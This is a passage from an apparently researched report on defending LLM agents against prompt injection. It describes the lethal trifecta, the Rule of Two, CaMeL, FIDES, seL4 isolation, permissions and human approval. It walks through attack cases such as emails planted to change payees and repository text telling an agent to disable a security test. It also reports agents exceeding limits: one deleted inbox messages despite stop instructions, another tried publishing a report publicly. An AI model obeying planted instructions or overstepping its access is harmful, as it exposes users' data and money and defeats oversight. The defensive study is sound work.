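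Chu (2026) makes a similar objection in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. The term "adversarial inputs" can cover both a mathematically crafted input that confuses the model and a false document that enters the agent's memory, yet developers would have to deal with the first in the model and the second in the memory system. Chu instead sorts attacks by which of seven system layers they target and which of four timescales they unfold over.

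Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no published defence for 7 of the 28 combinations, although three of those seven already had documented attacks. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that build up across several sessions, such as the false account number. Chu did all the sorting alone. The search also left out most conference talks and vendor reports, so these are gaps in academic research, and companies may have unpublished defences.

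### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a simple test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control and that might reach the model. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three capabilities into fetching private data and sending it out. Removing any one of them blocks this attack.

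GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting service, supplied all three parts of the trifecta. An agent could use it to read public bug reports that anyone can file, open a company's private code, and propose changes in a place where the attacker could read them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite this case as an example of supply chain vulnerabilities. That label might lead a team to check who made the tool, which in this case was GitHub. A team using the trifecta would instead examine the combination of abilities, which was the actual problem.

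Willison also warns that outbound channels are easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen data in that address, and so can one that gives the user a link.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the manufacturer has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates their bank details in the payment system, and that can't send anything out. This agent doesn't have the trifecta, but a planted instruction could make it change an account number, and the next routine payment would go to the attacker.

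### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and extends it to harmful actions. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something, such as a record or a file) or communicate externally.

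If a job needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, the agent must not work autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable means of validation.

The bank-details agent has all three properties, so it breaks the rule. The manufacturer could remove A by letting the agent read emails only from trusted senders. It could remove B by confining the agent to a test copy of the supplier records, but the agent would then be useless for this job. It could also restrict C by having a clerk approve each change. Trusting known senders would be the riskiest choice, because criminals sometimes take over a supplier's mailbox.

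The rule also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses external communication before gaining that access. Any instructions planted in the web pages it read can no longer make it send the company's data to anyone.

An agent can satisfy the rule and still cause harm. Meta describes a coding agent that works only with trusted material and can change live production systems, so it has B and C but not A. The rule does nothing to stop this agent from misunderstanding an instruction and deleting a database. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a supervised agent can still cause harm if its user clicks through a warning without thinking.

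In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can't change anything that matters to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

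Ayzenberg's reply answers much of the objection, but it leaves the designer to decide which systems count as sensitive. It also covers only harm to the agent's user. Meta's example of an agent with A and C is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites. A planted instruction could make that agent flood a stranger's website with false submissions without harming the company that runs the agent.

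### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

Both tests give a yes-or-no answer. An agent that can pay a supplier $50 may have the same properties under the Rule of Two as one that can pay $5 million. OpenAI's guide offers three ways to describe the difference.

An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read or do, and everywhere it can send data. Its blast radius is the harm it could do that the company's controls would not prevent. Its maximum completed effect is the worst result it can cause before another person or system has to make a separate decision.

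Suppose the invoice agent can make payments of up to $5,000 on its own. Its maximum completed effect may be $200,000, because it could make 40 such payments before anyone else had to decide anything. If the payment system required a person's approval once the day's total reached $20,000, the agent could lose at most $20,000 a day without that approval.

OpenAI uses these ideas to assess an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. The agent has broad reach because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring approval before a reply goes out controls only that action, and the agent might still disclose the records it has read by another permitted path. The company therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

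This method can mislead a team that counts an approval as independent when it isn't. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker corrupts an assistant's memory so that it falsely tells a finance employee that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. The agent can't complete a payment by itself, but the employee's decision depends entirely on what the agent said. A clerk who checks the account number against the original contract provides a real boundary because that check doesn't rely on the agent.

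### The procurement agent, step by step

The Five Eyes procurement scenario shows how to trace a path. The entry point is the minor tool that the attacker compromises. The company considered it low-risk, presumably because it can't do much by itself, but it can influence a much more powerful agent.

The attacker inherits the procurement agent's authority, which the company had made broad "to reduce friction" and which covers payments, contracts and email. Other agents had also come to trust the procurement agent's output, so false information from it may spread further.

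The attacker therefore changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the company takes longer to discover the attack because the logs look normal.

Although the agencies don't say which control would have stopped this attack, they advise that agents should never carry out high-impact actions without a person's prior approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. Here, that would mean an approval step outside the agent's control before any large payment or change to a contract. The attacker could then have produced only a payment request or a draft contract, without making a payment or a binding change.

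Other controls on the agencies' list would have helped less on their own. The requests would have passed an identity check because they came from the real agent. Checking permissions at every request would have made little difference while the permissions were so broad. A register of approved tools would have kept out unknown ones, but an attacker can compromise a tool after approval. Even the approval step wouldn't have stopped the attacker from reading contracts and emails, so the company would also have needed to narrow the agent's access.

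The scenario also exposes a weakness in the Rule of Two. A team would probably notice that this agent processes untrusted input, because it writes to vendors and presumably reads their replies. But if a similar agent had no outside correspondence and the team trusted its tools, it might appear to have only B and C, and the rule would let it run unsupervised. The compromised tool would then supply the untrusted input. OpenAI's guide avoids this mistake by advising companies to treat tool responses as untrusted too.

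### ATLAS and ATT&CK

A path from a malicious tool to a false payment covers only the agent's part of an attack. The intruder may also, for example, steal passwords beforehand or move to other systems afterwards. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains two public catalogues that help teams describe these steps.

MITRE ATT&CK catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers have used in real intrusions. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, and a technique is a way to achieve it. One tactic is lateral movement, which means spreading from the first compromised system to others in the same network. MITRE ATLAS similarly catalogues attacks on AI systems, including techniques such as prompt injection.

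In the procurement scenario, a team could use ATLAS to describe how the attacker manipulated the agent and ATT&CK to describe the compromise of the tool and any movement into the company's other systems. The team could then check whether it would detect each step. Security staff may already organise their alerts by ATT&CK technique, so the agent's threat model can use the same terms as the rest of their work.

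OpenAI recommends both catalogues, along with STRIDE, an older Microsoft checklist of threats such as impersonation, tampering and denial of service. The Five Eyes agencies recommend them too, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's separate list for language-model applications focus on weaknesses in the models. Attacks unique to agents may therefore be missing. ATT&CK also has gaps when the intruder uses an AI agent.

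The agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that examines how the parts of a system interact. It suits agents because harm can occur even when every part works as intended. The update agent that deleted the firewall logs had a working model, valid permissions and a clear request, but nothing compared its permissions with those of the person asking.

### How often these things happen

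None of these methods can measure how often an attack occurs. OWASP's contributors chose the ten risks they considered most critical for its list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call these risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but their announcement gives a specific case for only six of the ten. The other four are identity abuse, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust. Some of the cases came from researchers looking for flaws. Willison describes the attacks on GitHub's server and Microsoft 365 Copilot as researchers' reports, which show that the attacks were possible but not that criminals had used them.

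The evidence has improved since then. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's 2026 report on agent security catalogues published flaws, vendors' warnings and breaches, whereas the 2025 edition listed plausible threats. These records still aren't enough to calculate an incident rate, which would require knowing how many agents were running, for how long, and how many attacks went unnoticed or unreported. A risk may also have many recorded cases because it is easy for researchers to test.

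The Five Eyes agencies advise companies to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The manufacturer can estimate the impact of a false payment from the agent's spending limits and ask its bank whether it could get the money back, but it can't use a threat model to work out how likely a false payment is.

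## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Some designers assume that injections will sometimes succeed, and arrange the rest of the system so that an agent whose model obeys a stranger's email still can't do much harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of large language model (LLM) can offer reliable safety guarantees. Filters that look for injections help, but they are often language models themselves, so attackers can fool them too. Image recognition is a discouraging precedent, because after more than a decade of research, attackers can still alter a picture so that a classifier misreads it.

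These designs follow the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. Each design gives up some usefulness, because an agent restricted this way can't attempt every task.

### Six patterns

An action selector is the most restrictive of the paper's six designs. The model reads a request and picks an action from a fixed list, such as sending a customer the link to their last order. It never sees what the action returns, so text hidden in the order record can't influence it. But developers have to think of every action in advance, and the model can't look at a result and try something else. The manufacturer could use this design to answer a clerk who asks whether a supplier has been paid, but not to read invoices.

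With plan-then-execute, the model sees only the user's request when it decides which tools to call and in what order. If the user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step, though it can change what the email says. The agent also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected. Even a short plan can be risky. In one case study, an injection could get a file assistant to put sensitive files on a public network drive, even though the assistant was limited to commands for finding and moving files.

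The map-reduce pattern suits tasks that involve many documents. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The agent then sends the files marked yes. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly marked as an invoice, which a forged invoice would also achieve. However, each model reads only one file, so none can detect two invoices for the same delivery.

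Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's instructions and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text, has no tools, and stores its answer under a placeholder name. The privileged model can then request an email to "the address in VAR", and ordinary software fills in the address when it sends the email. A planted instruction may corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but the privileged model never sees that answer. It therefore can't act on what the text says, so the pattern can't handle requests such as "do whatever this email asks".

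In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a short program before any untrusted text arrives. The program can call tools and quarantined models and use conditions and loops, so it can do more than a fixed list of steps. The model still has to write code that accounts for the data the program will process. Planted text can't add a command to the program, but it can change the contents of an email the program was already going to send.

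Context minimisation protects against malicious users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the harness then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. The instruction can't affect the reply, but the model also can't use any legitimate details that the query left out.

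Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assessed these trade-offs by reasoning through ten applications, but didn't measure them. They expected a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because incoming emails should rarely decide what the assistant does. But the plan wouldn't protect the contents of the assistant's messages. Even if the assistant followed every step of the plan, an attacker's email could get it to hide confidential data in a draft reply, using invisible characters.

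### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, a technique computer scientists developed in the 1970s, restricts where data can go. Each piece of data carries a label, and ordinary software maintains the labels and enforces rules about them, so enforcement doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's version, called FIDES. Its labels record whether data came from a trusted source and who may read it. They pass to whatever the agent derives from the data. A summary is untrusted if any document behind it was untrusted, and only people who may read all the documents may read the summary. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Dee may read another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

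{Ann, Bo, Cy} ∩ {Bo, Cy, Dee} = {Bo, Cy}.

The harness checks each tool call against a fixed policy before it runs. One rule allows a consequential action only if it is based on trusted data. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

Suppose a supplier emails the manufacturer an invoice for $4,200 against order 1187 and mentions that it has moved to a new bank. A system with these labels could handle it as follows:

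1. A clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice for order 1187 if the amounts match. The harness labels this request as trusted, and the privileged model plans the job from it.
2. The harness fetches the supplier's email and labels its text untrusted.
3. A quarantined model extracts the amount and the new account number. Both values inherit the untrusted label, whether or not the email has fooled this model.
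4. The harness fetches the order from the company's own records, which the policy treats as trusted. It compares the two amounts and gets a yes. The email influenced this answer, so it is untrusted too, but the policy lets a plain yes or no decide whether the job continues.
5. The privileged model requests a payment of $4,200, taken from the order, to the account number taken from the email.
6. The policy forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. The account number did, so the harness refuses the call.

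This check does not depend on recognising an attack, so it stops a false notice of new bank details even if the notice contains no planted instruction. It also stops honest notices, so a clerk would have to phone the supplier on a number the company already had and update the supplier's record before the agent could pay the new account.

The labels that list permitted readers protect the manufacturer's secrets in a similar way. If the agent drafted a reply to this supplier that quoted a competitor's contract, the harness would block it, because the supplier isn't a permitted reader of that contract.

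### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), combines labels with the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as code in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter (the program that runs the plan) records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and a policy allows or denies each tool call and gives a reason. The rule in step 6 comes from *CaMeLoT*.

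CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted text can't add tool calls to the plan and that calls which break a policy don't run. This assumes the user's request is trustworthy and someone has written the right policies.

In FIDES, the model works step by step instead of writing a complete program in advance. It sees trusted results directly, while the harness replaces untrusted ones with placeholders. If the next step depends on a hidden email, a quarantined model can read it and answer in a limited form, such as yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost no room for an instruction. The main model can also open the email in full, but the harness then marks the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

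Its formal guarantee, "explicit secrecy", is that the agent won't directly pass secret data to anyone not permitted to read it. An observer might still infer something by seeing which tools the agent uses. For example, if the agent emails a lawyer only when a contract is in dispute, the email reveals the dispute. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because a stronger one would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. They also assume that the model, the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are right. In their tests, they treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they note that people may have shared it more widely.

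The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with policy checks on, after the researchers excluded three cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly.

### Gaps that researchers found in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee does not always hold. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warned that features of Python make strong guarantees about data hard to give, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identified specific leaks. One occurs when a program skips a step. Suppose a public note reads "rich", and the program changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the note, so CaMeL never labels it as depending on the balance. The agent may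 then send the note to anyone, revealing that the balance is high.

CaMeL's software also leaks information when it retries after a refusal, because it doesn't track what refusals reveal. Each refusal can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose labels also cover retries. They proved its guarantee with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a reviewer spotting every such leak.

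CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent for data on job applicants and told another to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator pasted into its request to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers' fix is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and keep the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix.

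An attacker may not need to change the plan of an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Because screens are unpredictable, the plan has to include several branches, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrated that a fake button can lead the agent down a dangerous branch that the plan permits. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) responds by giving each branch its own list of permitted tools and destinations. This reduces what an attacker gains by steering the agent into a branch, but it may not prevent the steering.

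CaMeLoT, the design by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the first tool call. CaMeL checks each call when the agent makes it, so it has no natural way to express a rule about order, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL couldn't express, so the test shows what the extra check adds, not how often real plans need it. Checks during the job are still needed because some facts, such as who currently has access to a file, aren't known in advance.

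### Agents isolated on the seL4 kernel

All these designs rely on software to enforce the limits, and that software can have flaws. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tried to make the enforcing software small enough to verify. seL4 is a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and in certain configurations a mathematical proof shows that programs can affect only what their permissions cover. These permissions are capabilities of the kind Hardy recommended.

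Alhindi used the seL4 microkernel to run a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Each agent and each tool sits in its own compartment, and an agent can use a tool only if the designer has given it a channel to that tool. The agent that reads emails has a channel only to the inbox, so an email with instructions to pay someone has no effect by itself. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can complete a payment alone. The kernel also identifies the calling agent to each tool, so a hijacked agent can't pretend to be another.

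But an email's text can still pass from agent to agent. Each agent in the team satisfied Meta's Rule of Two, though the team as a whole broke it. Alhindi tested this with an email from a supplier's usual address that contained a real invoice, a new bank account, and a note telling any AI assistant to update the bank's list of payees. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the supplier's account in 7. In one of those 7, it also changed two other suppliers' accounts. No payment went to the wrong account during the test, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payments would have gone to the new accounts.

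Alhindi solved this by replacing the email-reading agent with a simple program that uses no model and extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. This works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields, but it wouldn't work for an agent that has to summarise customers' complaints.

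Alhindi also ran AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks with GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could use every function, and 7% when it could use only those its task needed. These figures probably overstate the protection, because Alhindi took the list of needed functions from the benchmark's solutions. A company that has to set permissions before it knows the task would probably grant more. The test system also ran on an emulator that the proof of seL4 doesn't cover.

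Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the task required, and about half used the payment function to pay the attacker. The check in step 6 limits who receives the money, which a capability for the payment function doesn't do. Alhindi suggests adding such checks on top of the kernel's permissions.

### What still gets through

An attacker can do harm without making an agent do anything forbidden. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that gets the quarantined model to produce an empty summary of the user's messages. The agent then sends the summary to the right person, which breaks no rule. Similarly, the approving agent on seL4 can approve a false invoice, since approving invoices is its job.

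Someone also has to write the policies, and it is easy to make mistakes. Suppose the manufacturer guards payments but lets the agent update the supplier list from emails. An attacker could then email a false account number, and the policy would allow the next payment to it because the number came from the company's own list. To prevent this, the policy has to cover every tool that can write to a trusted record, or the account number has to keep its label in storage. FIDES's formal model labels stored data, but an existing accounts database may have nowhere to keep the labels.

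Open-ended work makes policies even harder to write. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant whose user wants a summary of the open issues in one project. The job needs two read-only tools, but a commonly used type of access key gives the agent about 40 tools in every project the user can reach. A narrower key would stop an agent that follows a planted instruction from reaching the user's other projects. But the next job might be to fix a program, which requires permission to write. Parkinson and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, short-term permissions that draw on a limited budget, with riskier permissions using more of it.

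When a design blocks a legitimate action, the usual remedy is to ask the user to approve it, but this fails if users approve everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission requests.

### The cost in completed tasks

The main objection to these designs is that agents using them complete too few tasks. In a test from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let through the fewest attacks, 2.5% compared with 17.5% with no defence, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor, while PromptArmor completed far more tasks.

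Other measurements also show a cost, though their starting points differ. None of the tasks in this table included an attack.

| Design and test | Model | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, four AgentDojo suites (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 84%, ordinary agent without checks | 50%, FIDES with checks |
| CaMeL, banking suite (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 67%, CaMeL with policies off | 38%, policies on |
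| seL4, banking and chat suites (Alhindi) | GPT-4o mini | 68%, every function available | 58%, only needed functions |

The FIDES percentages are simple averages of the four suites. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that is subject to the same policy checks. Alhindi describes the fall on seL4 as not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test couldn't rule out a real loss of that size.

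The designers reply that better models lose less performance. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled the placeholders more reliably. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

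This reply is convincing about the difficulty of planning without seeing the data, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies on what data could go where, and even a better planner can't complete a task that a policy forbids. When Garby and colleagues turned policies on in the banking suite, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 each completed 18 of 48 runs.

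Stronger models also weaken the case for accepting the drawbacks of these designs. Even without CaMeL, attacks in the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5. The researchers warn against treating these models as immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have got through every leading model in large tests. A company that trusts its model because it resists fixed attacks would still be relying on the model's judgement against a determined attacker.

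Garby and colleagues answer the objection another way, by writing exceptions into the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the plan can allow the agent to use an account number from that page. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

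In both successful attacks, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without the exception, Randori blocks this attack but also can't do the job when the file is genuine. The labels record only where a file came from, so they can't distinguish the genuine file from the false one, which differs only in its contents. Garby and colleagues regard such cases, which other research groups have also run into, as a limit of information-flow control in general.

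Costa and colleagues put 44% of the benchmark's banking tasks in this category, where the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. A benchmark counts a refused payment as a failure, but a company can pass it to a clerk, so how much refusals matter in practice depends on how often they happen. Suppliers rarely change banks, so the manufacturer's payment check would seldom interrupt its invoice agent. An agent that has to carry out whatever customers request by email would need an exception for almost every job.

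## Identity, permissions and human approval

Companies have long used accounts, permissions, network limits and approvals to control what employees and software can do. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security chiefs adapts these controls to agents. Unlike information-flow labels, most of these controls limit what an agent can do regardless of where the text it processes came from.

In one of the guide's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser (a component that reads structured text) in one of the company's private code repositories. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which proposes a change for colleagues to review. It is not allowed to bypass security controls or put code into production, the live systems that customers use. But the repository also contains text with instructions for the agent to install an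 unapproved software package and switch off a security test.

### One task from request to log

Put in order, the guide's advice would work roughly like this for the parser bug:

1. The developer signs in through the company's single sign-on system and asks for the fix.
2. The agent's runtime, meaning the running copy of its software, proves its own identity. The platform that hosts the runtime vouches for it, so nobody has to give the agent a password.
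3. The company's authorisation service issues a task token. This digital record names the developer and the runtime, states the purpose (fix the parser bug) and sets the scope (this repository, the approved tests, a draft pull request).
4. To read the code, the harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that works only for this repository and this kind of action. The credential stays out of the text the model receives, so a planted instruction can't get the model to reveal it.
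5. The code-hosting service checks each request against the credential and its own rules. It lets the agent read files and open the draft, but refuses a request to merge the change into the main code.
6. The log records who asked for the work, which agent did it, under which task, what the agent did, any approval or refusal, and what changed as a result.
7. When the task ends, the temporary permissions expire.

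The planted instruction has limited effect in this system because the company's package rules block the unapproved package and the repository's settings stop the agent from disabling the test. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, so a colleague has to review the draft carefully.

Each request needs a task token that connects it to a particular job, as well as the runtime's identity, because the same runtime might fix a bug for one developer and write documentation for another within the hour. Software can check the token's scope exactly, since limits such as "this repository" and "draft only" have clear meanings. It is harder to check whether a request serves the job's purpose, because a person or another model has to judge, for example, whether an edit helps to fix a parser.

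An agent's log is useful only if the agent can't alter it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise companies to deny agents write access to logs and to have a person review any request to delete them. They also warn that the logs can be so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find what matters.

### Shared keys and borrowed identities

Suppose the company skips the tokens and gives five agents the same permanent key to all its repositories. The code-hosting service can no longer identify which agent made a request, for whom, or for which task. Every agent has as much access as the one that needs the most. A thief who copies the key can use it until staff replace it, which they may hesitate to do because it interrupts all five agents. Stolen tokens have led to breaches of deployed systems.

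The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of agents, so that services can refuse any key that isn't in the register. They also recommend that companies issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

An agent that uses a developer's own login is impersonating the developer. The login identifies only the developer, so the code-hosting service gives the agent all the developer's permissions, including permission to merge code. With delegation, the credential identifies both the agent and the developer it is working for. The service can then let the developer merge code but refuse the same request from the agent, and the log shows which of them acted.

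Delegation can also prevent some confused-deputy problems. A careful system would give an agent only the permissions that both it and the person asking have. In the agencies' scenario of the update agent that deleted firewall logs, if the person asking could request patches but not delete logs, the agent's permissions for the job would be

{install patches, delete logs} ∩ {install patches} = {install patches}.

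Parkinson and colleagues distinguish authority that a user delegates to an agent from authority that a company issues to the agent's own identity. An agent that runs overnight without a user's request needs the second kind, so the company has to set the limits of that authority in advance.

Companies tend to set such limits too loosely. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need either. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

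### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

OpenAI's guide treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, because neither is enough on its own. If a developer sees a coding agent behaving strangely and ends the task, the agent may already have passed an access token to a build service, which can keep using it until it expires. If the security team revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent keeps everything it has read and can use any other credentials it holds. Responders need to stop the agent, revoke its access, block new credentials, and check whether other services are still carrying out work the agent started.

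Short-lived credentials limit this problem, but an agent can do a lot in 15 minutes. The guide also recommends running drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data.

Telling an agent to stop isn't a reliable substitute for a working stop control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued after the researcher told it to stop. Both instructions were only text in the model's input. A working stop control would have shut down the process or cut off its access to the mailbox.

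### Registries, gateways and tools that change

A tool registry lists the tools a company has approved, who is responsible for each, what each should do and which agents may use it. A gateway sits between the agents and their tools and enforces the list. Without these controls, an agent that discovers an unknown MCP server could start using it.

OpenAI advises companies to approve a service's actions one by one. For example, a coding agent might need to search a bug-tracking system but not change its settings.

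Approval also has to cover changes to a tool. An update may let a read-only connection write data, which would give the agent a permission that nobody approved. The gateway should block the new action until the tool's owner reviews it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend approving specific versions of tools for similar reasons.

This catches changes that a tool declares, but the tool's description may be incomplete or false. Yan built a gateway in which a language model reads each tool's description and classifies what the tool can do, such as send, delete or spend. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the model's instructions, the model agreed with human reviewers on the main action 90% of the time and on the full set of actions 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the model may do better on ordinary ones. The reviewers also saw only the descriptions, so the test couldn't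 detect tools that do something their descriptions omit.

### Sandboxes and outbound traffic

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. The harness doesn't provide one automatically. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands locally, but it needs permission to use the network.

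Restricting outbound traffic removes one part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company does this for its own staff. Codex can reach destinations it is expected to need, is blocked from known unwanted ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

Data can still leave through a permitted destination. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case inside Anthropic in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A list of permitted websites might not have helped, because developers often need such sites. Anthropic's check now also takes into account whether the repository receiving the code is public or private.

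Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Permissions that are harmless alone

Reading customer records and emailing outsiders can each be harmless, but an agent that can do both could leak the records. OpenAI's guide therefore tells companies to test combinations of tools as well as each tool separately. It also warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted outbound traffic can get around controls on individual tools.

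Parkinson and colleagues propose a list of combinations that no agent may hold, such as all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Their system would also track what an agent has already done in a session. Suppose the coding agent has processed untrusted text and read private code, then gives up its access to the code and requests internet access. The system would deny the request because the code is still in the text the model is working from. The restriction would end only when the harness discarded that text and started a new session.

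Dangerous combinations can also arise across several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve someone else's access. A second agent that can influence the first gains some of that power. Parisel's method links two agents if their combined reach exceeds a threshold the company has chosen and they can either communicate or one can write something the other reads. The company then looks for risky combinations among the linked agents. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company. The method shows where harm is possible, but a link doesn't mean one agent can control another.

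### How carefully people read approval requests

OpenAI and the Five Eyes agencies both want an independent decision, often from a person, before an agent takes important actions such as putting code into production. Whether this works depends on how carefully people read the requests. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents may ask for permission many times a day.

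*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or other outside tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote were hardly any better at checking the agents' other actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

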